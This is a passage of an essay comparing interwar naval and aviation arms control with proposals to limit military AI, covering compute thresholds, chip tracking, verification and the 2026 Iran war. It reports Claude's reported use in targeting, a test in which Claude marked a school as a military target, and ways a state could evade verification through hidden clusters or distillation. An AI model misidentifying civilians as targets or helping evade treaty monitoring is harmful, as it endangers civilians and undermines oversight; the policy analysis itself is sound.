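However, Airminded points out that the Ju 52s used as bombers in Spain and Poland did not come from airlines. The air force ordered them as military aircraft. They show that a factory and a successful design could serve both civil and military purposes, but not that a government could take over an airline and attack a city the next day. No country tried that on a large scale in the Second World War, by which time most airliners would have been easy targets for fighters.

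Holman (2013), in *The shadow of the airliner*, calls the converted airliner "a mirage" that nevertheless affected the debates on disarmament and rearmament. That description fits the late 1930s but seems too strong for 1932, when the delegates were planning for a world without the fighters and purpose-built bombers that later made converted airliners useless. Holman finds that public warnings about converted airliners faded only after rearmament began in earnest in 1935 and the number of purpose-built bombers grew.

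### Why the plans failed

Dual use directly held up the negotiations. According to the League of Nations, a conference committee reported that it could make no final recommendation on any question about aircraft until governments had decided how to control civil aviation. A delegation that did not want limits on bombers could therefore delay them by waiting for an agreement on civil aviation.

The powers never reached that agreement. The Air Commission met for the last time on 17 March 1933, the day after Britain presented its draft, according to Hansard (1936). Germany's departure in October removed the country whose airlines worried the others most, and by the summer of 1934 the conference had nearly collapsed. A year later Eden told parliament that it was pointless to press for more talks on civil aviation until the powers had reached a wider understanding.

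Time reported that Britain sold Germany 80 aircraft engines as commercial goods in 1934, while diplomacy was failing. The French embassy suggested that such engines could power bombers, and received a curt reply. British law required a licence to export war supplies, but a powerful engine did not have to be classed as war supplies.

Historians differ on how much fear of converted airliners explains the international schemes. Holman traces the British enthusiasm to two beliefs, that international law could prevent war and that nothing could stop a bomber. Waqar Zaidi, in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021), argues that British supporters also wanted international control partly because they admired the aeroplane, took national pride in aviation and British science, and expected Britain to have a leading role. Zaidi finds a stronger commercial motive in the 1940s, when British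 plans for an international air system were partly meant to protect British airlines from American competition.

Scovill attributes the failure more to the Depression, the quarrel between France and Germany, and Japan's conflict with China. This seems right, because even if airliners had been useless as bombers, France would still have wanted guarantees, Germany would still have demanded equality, and Britain would still have wanted to bomb rebels in its empire. Dual use meant that governments had to settle the future of their airlines as well as their air forces, and it gave reluctant governments a respectable reason for delay.

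### From airlines to atomic energy

Supporters of international control later applied the same approach to atomic energy. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism* (2021) treats the aviation and atomic energy campaigns as part of one history, in which British and American internationalists hoped to keep the peace by controlling and using the technologies that threatened it.

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage the most dangerous atomic activities, including the production of fissile material. National governments could do safer work under licence. France had proposed a similar division in 1932, with small civil aircraft under national control and large ones under an international body. In both cases planners doubted that inspection alone would be enough. The same doubt appears in some proposals for international control of AI.

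The atomic plan had one advantage over the French one: no country yet had a civil nuclear power industry, so there were no established companies to buy out and no equivalent of profitable air routes to share. It failed anyway because the Soviet Union would not accept international control on American terms while the United States still had the only atomic bombs.

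## Where military and civilian AI separate

The Allies used speed, load and range to separate civil aeroplanes from military ones in Germany, and in 1932 France proposed using weight. A comparable rule for AI would need a feature that military systems have and civilian ones lack. Whether such a feature exists depends on which part of an AI system the rule covers, because a missile that uses AI is plainly a weapon, but examining a chip shows almost nothing about its purpose.

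### The dead-zone forecast

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges", a forecast they base on both of their measures. Any sign of whether a system is military or civilian will probably lie deep in its code, so a foreign government would need access to its inner workings to tell. But AI is also becoming part of many weapons and commercial products, and an inspector who studied one system's algorithms might learn about the others. Governments would therefore refuse the only kind of inspection that could show whether a system was military. The forecast is little more than a paragraph long, and AI is not among the 24 technologies they tested.

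*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the same two measures to AI in more detail. Hickey worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but the "GPT" in the title stands for general-purpose technology, a technology that is useful across a whole economy, as electricity is. The paper is about foundation models, which learn from very broad data and can do many kinds of work. Hickey agrees that these models are highly integrated, but rates their distinguishability separately at each stage of development.

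The table applies Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes to six steps between the chip factory and the battlefield. The last column gives Hickey's rating where there is one.

| Step | Physical form | Development | Deployment | Conversion to military use | Hickey's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly the same | Same factories | Overlapping | None needed | Low to medium |
| Data centres | Mostly the same | Same | Often shared | As fast as changing the job | Low to medium |
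| General training | No visible difference | Same | Same | None needed | Low for data, very low for algorithms |
| Adaptation | No visible difference | Sometimes different data | Varies | Fast and cheap | None |
| Classified networks | No visible difference | Extra security and testing | Distinct but hidden | Moderate | Medium for software |
| Weapons | Often different | Often separate | Distinct | Slow for missiles, fast for small drones | High for hardware |

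### Chips, data centres and general training

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. The same chip can run software that prices insurance or software that finds tanks in photographs. Governments can trace advanced chips better than most civilian goods, partly because a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. But a chip's location does not show who is using it. Hickey calls controls on compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) a coarse tool because they often reduce civilian and military capacity together.

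Hickey did see one possible difference between military and civilian chips, expecting military systems to run on older types even after they began to include foundation models. Armed forces in the field often value durability and security above speed, and the AI they were using in 2024 needed far less compute than a commercial chatbot. Older chips still make sense for a missile or a small drone, but Hickey's expectation fits less well with the 2026 war on Iran, in which American forces reportedly used large commercial models of the kind that normally run on advanced chips in data centres.

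A data centre is a building full of such chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. Hickey suggests that its heat and its use of electricity and water, measured by satellites and other sensors, could indicate whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Neither activity is specifically military. Conversion is also much quicker than it was for ships. The liner Carmania needed about a week in dock to become a warship, but a data centre's operator can switch the same machines to a different job without refitting them.

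Documents can reveal more about a data centre's military use than the building does. According to *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), the US government defended a data centre belonging to Elon Musk in court by citing the use of its AI in strikes on Iran. The public can use Grok as an ordinary chatbot, and no satellite photograph could have shown Grok's part in the war. Similarly, the Cunard agreement revealed more about Mauretania's intended wartime role than the ship itself did.

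The next step is to train a general model. A language model starts by predicting the next word in a vast collection of text, much of it from the internet, and learns patterns that help it write, translate and solve problems. Some of the resulting abilities, such as long-term planning, are as useful to a general staff as to a company. A relatively small file stores what the model has learned as a long list of numbers, called weights. An American intelligence officer could study Taigei's long, slender hull and suspect a future carrier, but a file of weights offers no such clue. The file is also easy to copy, so even a rival that had counted every data centre might not know how many copies existed.

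Narrow training data can make a model's purpose clearer. A White House order of October 2023, since revoked, set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences than for general models. A model trained only on radar signals or missile tracks would also stand out to anyone who could see its data, but the most capable recent models are general ones.

### Adapting a general model

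Developers can adapt a trained model through fine-tuning, a second, much cheaper round of training on a smaller, specialised data set. A model that already recognises objects in photographs could learn from satellite images to detect when a rival moves its missiles. Hickey points out that an inspector would learn more about the developer's purpose from this smaller data set than from the original training data. But the inspector would also see what the military's satellites can photograph, which is the kind of disclosure that Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse.

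Often a model can be put to military use without retraining. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, said it had disrupted an Iran-linked account. IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026) reports that the account had used Claude to analyse public information about American naval forces and develop recommendations for targeting them. It is unclear whether Iran used the results in any operation. The American armed forces were also using Claude models.

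Even so, a model that takes on a military task may do it badly. Vals, which tests AI models, ran one version of Claude through a simulated targeting exercise. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026), the model marked a primary school as a military target in 69 to 72 per cent of trials. An armed force that cared about such errors would need time to test and correct the model, which would slow conversion somewhat.

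Hickey proposes to measure the link between civilian and military progress as a ratio:

conversion rate = *y* ÷ *x*

Here *x* is the percentage improvement in civilian capability and *y* is the resulting percentage improvement in military capability. If a model became 10 per cent better at civilian work and this made military systems 2 per cent better, the rate would be 0.2. In 2024 Hickey judged the rate low, because models were unreliable and armed forces had to test them and retrain staff. Nobody seems to have measured it since, but the extensive use of AI in the Iran war suggests it has risen.

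A rate close to 1 means that a rival should worry about civilian progress, not that the rival will mistake a civilian system for a military one. Hickey treats such a rate as a sign of low distinguishability, but better steel and turbines improved both liners and battleships, and anyone could still tell the ships apart.

### Classified networks

For secret work, an armed force can run a model on a classified network, a set of government computers with no connection to the public internet. The users have security clearances, and the model can draw on intelligence reports that no commercial customer would see. Officials inside the government can therefore tell military AI from civilian AI quite easily at this step.

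A military model on a classified network is as separate from civilian models as a missile in a silo is from a civilian rocket. Foreign governments could see the silos from orbit, but they cannot see which models run on a classified network. To check what a model was doing, inspectors would need access to a system that might also hold war plans and the names of informants.

### Claude, Maven and the school at Minab

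The 2026 war on Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February, is the most prominent case of a commercial model in military use. The Maven Smart System, built on software from the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose and strike targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the two countries hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month.

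The first day's total averaged at least one target every 86 seconds. Officers could have spent longer than that reviewing each one, because many could work in parallel and they may have prepared targets before the war. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to check that targets were legitimate.

One of the places hit that day was a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Bloomberg had earlier counted at least 123 children among the dead, according to the summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). American officials have told several news organisations that US forces were involved.

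The evidence that the military uses Claude is strong, but the evidence linking Claude to this strike is weak. A federal court order of April 2026, reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), states that the Defense Department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, writes that the targeting platform runs Claude. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, traces the reported link between Claude and Minab to a March Washington Post article. None of these sources establishes whether Claude handled information about the school or recommended it as a target.

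Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which trained Claude, said in June that he did not know what role the model had played. A foreign government watching from outside would have even less chance of finding out.

The extent to which AI was to blame is also disputed. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than the article's own summary of an unreleased review, which lists reliance on Palantir's system alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the basic problem was that the site had changed but the military's record of it had not. A human analyst with the same record could have made the same mistake. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that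 AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing procedures.

### Limits that suppliers write into contracts

Amodei said that using Claude in the strike would not have broken Anthropic's rules, because a human makes the final decision. Anthropic had a separate dispute with the Pentagon over those rules.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war began. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk,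 and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic's two prohibitions divided military work into permitted and forbidden kinds rather than separating military from civilian use. On Amodei's reading, Claude could help plan a bombing campaign as long as a person approved each strike. Compliance with the first prohibition depended on how officers made decisions, which no outsider could see.

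The Pentagon argued that the limits were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered both subjects, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. If so, accepting them would have changed little in practice. Its deeper objection was about who should decide. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

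The courts have split, partly because the government relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

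As the judges' concern suggests, an AI company may be able to change how its model behaves after the sale, whereas a shipyard could not disable a cruiser's guns after delivering it. Armed forces that share the Pentagon's fear may want versions of models that only they control. Over time, this could make military and civilian models less alike, and Hickey expects such specialisation to make them easier to distinguish.

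For now, the limits AI suppliers set on military use do little to reassure a rival government. A government that dislikes one company's terms can hire another, and Grok was available for the same war. Krishan also reports that the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, found in 2026 that the industry was reversing its bans on military work. The Pentagon considered Claude a security risk but still allowed up to 180 days to remove it, which suggests that Claude was already deeply embedded in its systems.

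### Weapons, sensors and target lists

AI is easiest to recognise as military when it is part of a weapon. Hickey rates hardware as highly distinguishable because weapons are specialised, expensive to repurpose and tested visibly. The software inside may be specialised too. A drone has to navigate and react immediately using only a small onboard computer, so it tends to use different models from an office assistant. Hickey therefore thinks limits on weapons platforms would be more practical than limits on general models.

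Hickey's example is Aegis, an American system that can shoot down short- and medium-range missiles but does badly against longer-range ones. By deploying it, the United States could signal that it was defending itself against Iran and not Russia. A more general model might be able to predict the path of any missile, which would make that signal harder to send, though the interceptors would still have a limited range.

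The high rating for hardware does not apply to every weapon. Vaynman and Volpe place modern drones in the dead zone because many military drones look the same as civilian ones. The boundary between general models and specialised weapons software is also weakening. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that defence contractors already sell software that assigns tasks to drones automatically, and that several have partnered with leading AI companies.

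A weapon's autonomy is harder to see than the weapon itself. A drone that a person steers and one that selects its own targets can have identical bodies and different software. Both are military, as were the naval auxiliaries that Japan designed to become carriers, so the ambiguity does not come from civilian use. Fujimoto and Benz recall a similar problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can yet do the same for an AI model, because methods for examining a model's inner workings do not give conclusive results.

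Targeting data are more clearly military. The outdated record of the Minab school, for example, belonged to a military database with no civilian equivalent. Many of the sensors that supply such databases, including missile-warning radars, are also specialised for military use. However, some of the raw data are civilian. The Iran-linked account that Anthropic disrupted used public sources, including photograph captions and the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast to identify themselves.

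Because AI systems are so hard to tell apart, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to regulate how states use AI than what they possess, for example by requiring a person to approve every strike. They admit that other governments could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. At Minab the damage was obvious at once, but almost nine months later the Pentagon had not released its findings, and other governments had no reliable way to tell how carefully anyone had checked the target.

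## Does dual use make AI unlike warships? The argument premise by premise

If armed forces can use the same AI models as insurers and schools, the naval treaties may seem to hold no lessons for AI. People who reject the precedent for this reason rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The warships that the treaties limited had no civilian counterpart.
2. Governments could limit them for that reason.
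3. Nobody can tell military AI from civilian AI.
4. AI contains nothing that governments could count as they counted hulls.

Premises 1 and 2 explain why the naval treaties worked, and premises 3 and 4 explain why an AI treaty would fail. AI could still be too hard to limit even if the naval explanation is wrong, so each premise should be tested separately.

### Did warships lack a civilian counterpart?

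The table scores five types of weapon on the four attributes that Vaynman and Volpe use to measure distinguishability. "High" means an observer between the wars could easily tell the military version from the civilian one. These scores are judgements, as Vaynman and Volpe's are.

| Type | Physical form | Development | Deployment | Time to convert a civilian version | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
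| Battleship | High | High | High | Impossible | High |
| Fleet carrier | High | Medium | High | 15 to 18 months, for unfinished liners designed for it | High |
| Light carrier | High | Low | High | 3 to 12 months | Medium |
| Cruiser | High | Medium | High | About a week, for patrol work only | Medium |
| Aircraft (bombers of the 1920s) | Low | Low | Medium | Perhaps hours | Low |

The overall scores for light carriers and cruisers depend on which attribute matters most. A liner in service is easy to tell from a cruiser, but a planner worried about the first month of a war would care more about how soon the liner could be armed.

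Vaynman and Volpe give every surface ship from 1869 to 2020 the same high score. Yet under their own code book, coders should consider whether one subtype is clearly military while another is harder to classify, which suggests scoring subtypes separately. They also assessed conversion speed for air-defence systems and helicopters, but not for ships. Separate scores would have left the score for battleships unchanged and made light carriers and cruisers doubtful cases.

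The premise is therefore true of most of what the 1922 treaty limited. Capital ships accounted for 1,715,000 of the 2,186,000 tons in its national ceilings, or 78 per cent, and carriers for the rest. The premise is less true of the 1930 treaty, which also limited the total tonnage of cruisers.

### Is that why governments could limit them?

Whether a weapon had a civilian counterpart did not consistently determine whether governments limited it, as it should have if the lack of one had made limits possible. They limited carriers in 1922, although Argus had already shown that a liner could become one. They set no ceiling on total cruiser tonnage that year but agreed one in 1930, when liners were just as convertible. They never limited airships, although their own experts thought they could control them. Japan left the system over its ratio, although battleships were as easy to recognise as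 ever.

Politics explains these outcomes better. Arms Control Wonk (2012), an arms control blog, stresses that Hughes knew neither the American public nor Congress would support a vigorous naval build-up. Costlow similarly attributes the 1922 agreement to several factors coming together, at a time when arms control had seemed unlikely.

Aircraft are the best evidence for the premise, because the Washington experts called the growth of civil aviation an insuperable objection to limits. But Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and point out that governments once regulated particular military uses of such general technologies without trying to control the underlying science. In their view, the rules on submarines and aircraft failed because of how these weapons worked in war, not because governments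 could not define them or limit their civilian use. The law required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it, which exposed the submarine to attack even if the ship was only lightly armed.

This is convincing for submarines, which had hardly any civilian use, but less so for aircraft, given what the Washington experts wrote. The naval powers could more easily tolerate liners that converted slowly or made poor warships than airliners that might quickly become good bombers. A civilian counterpart therefore obstructs a treaty when it converts quickly and well. AI is a difficult case by this standard, because a data centre can switch to military work without refitting.

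### When does a treaty need to tell military AI from civilian AI?

The claim that military and civilian AI look alike is largely correct for general models. But governments need to tell them apart only if a treaty exempts civilian use. The Washington treaty exempted merchant ships from its limits, so governments had to decide when a merchant ship became a warship. A treaty banning all ships above 10,000 tons would have avoided that decision, but it would also have ended the building of large liners.

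The equivalent for AI is a limit on all large training runs, whoever conducts them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt development of AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They fear that such a system could cause human extinction whether an army or a hospital trains it.

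The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that AI chips perform. It would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

The draft would also presume that anyone who broke these limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence. This would remove the question of purpose, which weakened Article XIV, the naval rule on merchant ships.

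Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan gives up beneficial capabilities, and the loss would be large. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train more capable general ones at anything like the present scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues consider the loss worthwhile because many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent. Readers who think the danger is remote will judge the trade-off differently.

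The draft would allow exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety tests, including some above the limit. Inspectors would have to decide whether a supposedly medical model could also do general work. They would have more evidence than a naval attaché looking at a liner, because developers would have to show them all the training code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP.

A universal limit thus makes detection easier but worsens the problem of disclosure, because inspectors would have to enter commercial laboratories that a treaty on military AI might not have covered. It also would not restrain military use of existing models.

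### Counting chips

Fujimoto and Benz report that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison contrasted nuclear weapons, which are physical and need extensive infrastructure, with AI, which is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. Governments could hardly count AI models, since anyone with a model's file can copy it. But they could count the specialised chips used for training, because a leading model needs thousands of them running for weeks or months.

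The amount of computation in a training run is

training compute = number of chips × speed of each × utilisation × time

The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second. Scher and colleagues would ban any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At 50% utilisation, meaning half their maximum speed, 16 of these chips would need about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. A limit on the size of unmonitored clusters can therefore help enforce a limit on total computation.

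Chips are much harder to keep track of than battleships. The 1922 treaty named 70 ships. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the buildings that house just 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think owners could be found for many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The same proportion of the 1922 list would be three or four ships.

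AI chips are easier to count at the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Production is concentrated in a few firms, much as only a few yards and gun works could produce a battleship. This concentration is the strongest reason to doubt that AI has nothing to count.

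### Checking a declared training run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that owners accurately described the computing they declared, and that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret.

Inspectors could begin at a declared data centre by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start this kind of inspection immediately. The operator would then declare the code, data and resulting model for each job. Inspectors could repeat a small part of the work on computers that both sides trusted and see whether the results matched. They could also use power meters to estimate how much computing the chips had done. If the declared jobs did not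 account for all of it, the operator might have hidden one.

Utilisation is the hardest part of the formula to check, much as draught was for cruisers, because an inspector can count chips more easily than measure how heavily they were used. Baker and colleagues list estimating utilisation and the corresponding power use among the problems researchers still have to solve.

They propose six layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence independently:

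- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Governments could start soon on the layers that rely on people, but a determined state could probably evade the technical ones until engineers develop and test them further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise finds that most of the mechanisms best suited to treaties still need research or are speculative. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a more optimistic estimate, that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Even then, they would first have to build and install special equipment, whereas the naval powers only had to read shipping news and look at harbours.

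In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre doubted that occasional inspections of military software would work, because a government could update the software after the inspectors left. They thought limits on computing hardware were more promising. A violator would need a great many chips, so even controls that let some through could help. But they warned that better algorithms would reduce the number of chips required, and that a trained model needs far less computing power to run than it took to train.

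### Finding a hidden data centre

Undeclared facilities are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a facility must be before inspectors can no longer find it. The table shows their descriptions alongside the time each size of facility would need for an illegal training run, assuming the chips run at half their maximum speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Outward signs | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
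|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None; fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months | 640 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hotel | 23 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 2 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same, on a larger scale | 6 hours | 8 months |

Satellites can reliably find facilities of about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody has tried to hide them. The evidence comes from a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

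Two of the eight proposals in the comparison would ban training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. To break that limit within a year, a government would need a site so large that it would be hard to hide. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is much harder to enforce, because 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could reach it in just over three weeks. A lower limit leaves a wider margin of safety if inspectors can find violations, but it also makes violations harder to find.

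Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of searching for rogue data centres. Tracking new chips would not account for those already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would still have to look for these older chips, even if they soon made up a small share of the world's computing power, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored.

### How better algorithms erode a threshold

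The treaty ton did not change between 1922 and 1936, and designers learned only slowly to do more with it. AI developers are getting more out of each unit of computation at a much faster rate. Scher and colleagues assume that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about six.

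Suppose a model needs 10²⁴ FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, after *n* years it will be

10²⁴ ÷ *r*ⁿ FLOP

With *r* = 3, the requirement takes 4.2 years to drop below 10²² FLOP, the level below which the draft treaty requires no approval. With *r* = 6, it takes 2.6 years. The treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller facilities.

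*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to expect slower erosion. It attributes most of the measured gains to two major advances and finds that small training runs benefit much less than large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of progress may have improved efficiency only about 20 times, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000 times. If so, a limit on large runs would also keep developers from getting the full benefit of better algorithms. But 10¹⁶ is a hundred-millionth of the proposed limit, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly a threshold of 10²⁴ would erode.

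Scher and colleagues would slow this erosion by banning some AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce such a ban, including interviews, search warrants and automated checks of computer code. Small experiments would escape most of them. According to research that Scher cites, around half of the innovations behind two leading language models needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Testing whether an idea still works at full scale takes far more computing power, which would be easier to detect. Enforcement would also be easier because fairly few people, probably tens of thousands, can advance the field. But Scher expects AI systems to do much of the research in future, and anyone can copy these systems and run them in secret.

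No interwar treaty tried to restrict research like this. The naval powers limited ships but left their designers free to study hulls and engines. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Some critics fear that monitoring scientists would strengthen authoritarian governments, and Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more. This reply will persuade only people who think that someone might build superintelligence if research is not restricted.

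### Computation after training

A developer can also make a model more capable after training by using more computing power for each answer, for example to reason at greater length or to make many attempts and choose the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could match one trained above it this way. The danger is limited because some techniques stop helping beyond a certain point.

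The same paper suggests a rule covering every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and models above a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, if their developers had trained them further to benefit from long reasoning. The 1930 naval treaty similarly combined criteria, exempting auxiliaries only if they stayed below limits on both speed and armament. But a shipyard needed months to add what the treaty had kept off an auxiliary, whereas an AI company can extend a model's reasoning simply by allocating more chips.

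Companies could also get around some thresholds through distillation, in which a large "teacher" model helps to train a smaller one. If a law applied only to models on sale, a company could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it private and sell a smaller model distilled from it. A ban on large training runs would cover the teacher too, if inspectors could find the run.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that training thresholds remain useful as a first screen but cannot work alone. Scher and colleagues concede that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more invasive monitoring. Their draft would therefore work best if governments adopted it before anyone had trained such a model.

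### Monitoring as spying

Even inspectors who could measure all this might learn too much. Daley examines a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without having to limit their training. Each would get some warning of the other's progress. A government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to give that warning, so the agreement depends on both sides thinking a decisive lead is unlikely.

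A monitor checking a declaration might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same information would show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national security work. A rival could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

Daley expects this to set off a feedback loop. A government that fears spying releases less information, which makes its rival more uncertain and gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more intrusive checks, and these increase the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. The naval powers avoided this problem because a battleship could be seen from outside the dockyard.

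Baker and colleagues hope to break the link by using devices that both sides have examined and that analyse sensitive data confidentially. Daley wants the inspected government to be able to verify exactly what such a system collected and passed on, a property he calls filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would protect a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

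Governments would also have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements, not scientific findings. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

### Limits on conduct

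Governments could instead restrict how armed forces use AI systems, without restricting the systems themselves. Such a rule would apply only to military acts, so nobody would have to decide whether a model is civilian. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous warships should behave near other vessels, including giving clear signals before using force. Other navies could see whether a ship followed these rules, whatever software it was running.

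They see two weaknesses. A government could change a ship's behaviour overnight with a software update, and outsiders cannot see many important uses of AI. A rival could not tell whether AI had a role in nuclear command or, as with Maven, how carefully an officer had checked a target.

Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have usually held up better in war than rules like these, which allow a weapon in some circumstances but not others. Britain and Germany both entered the Second World War hoping to avoid the bombing of cities. In August 1940 German aircraft missed their target and bombed central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. An AI system that misidentified a target could end an agreement in the same way, without anyone deciding to break it.

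A more successful rule bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban depends on a weapon's intended use rather than its power, and governments have so far observed it. But Lamberth and Scharre also conclude that arms control works best for weapons that armed forces do not especially value, and the war on Iran suggests that they value AI highly.

Lamberth and Scharre also propose limiting physical features that observers can see. If governments feared swarms of small drones that choose their own human targets, they could ban all small armed drones, including those that a person steers. Inspectors would not need to examine the software, but armed forces would lose some weapons that nobody wanted to ban.
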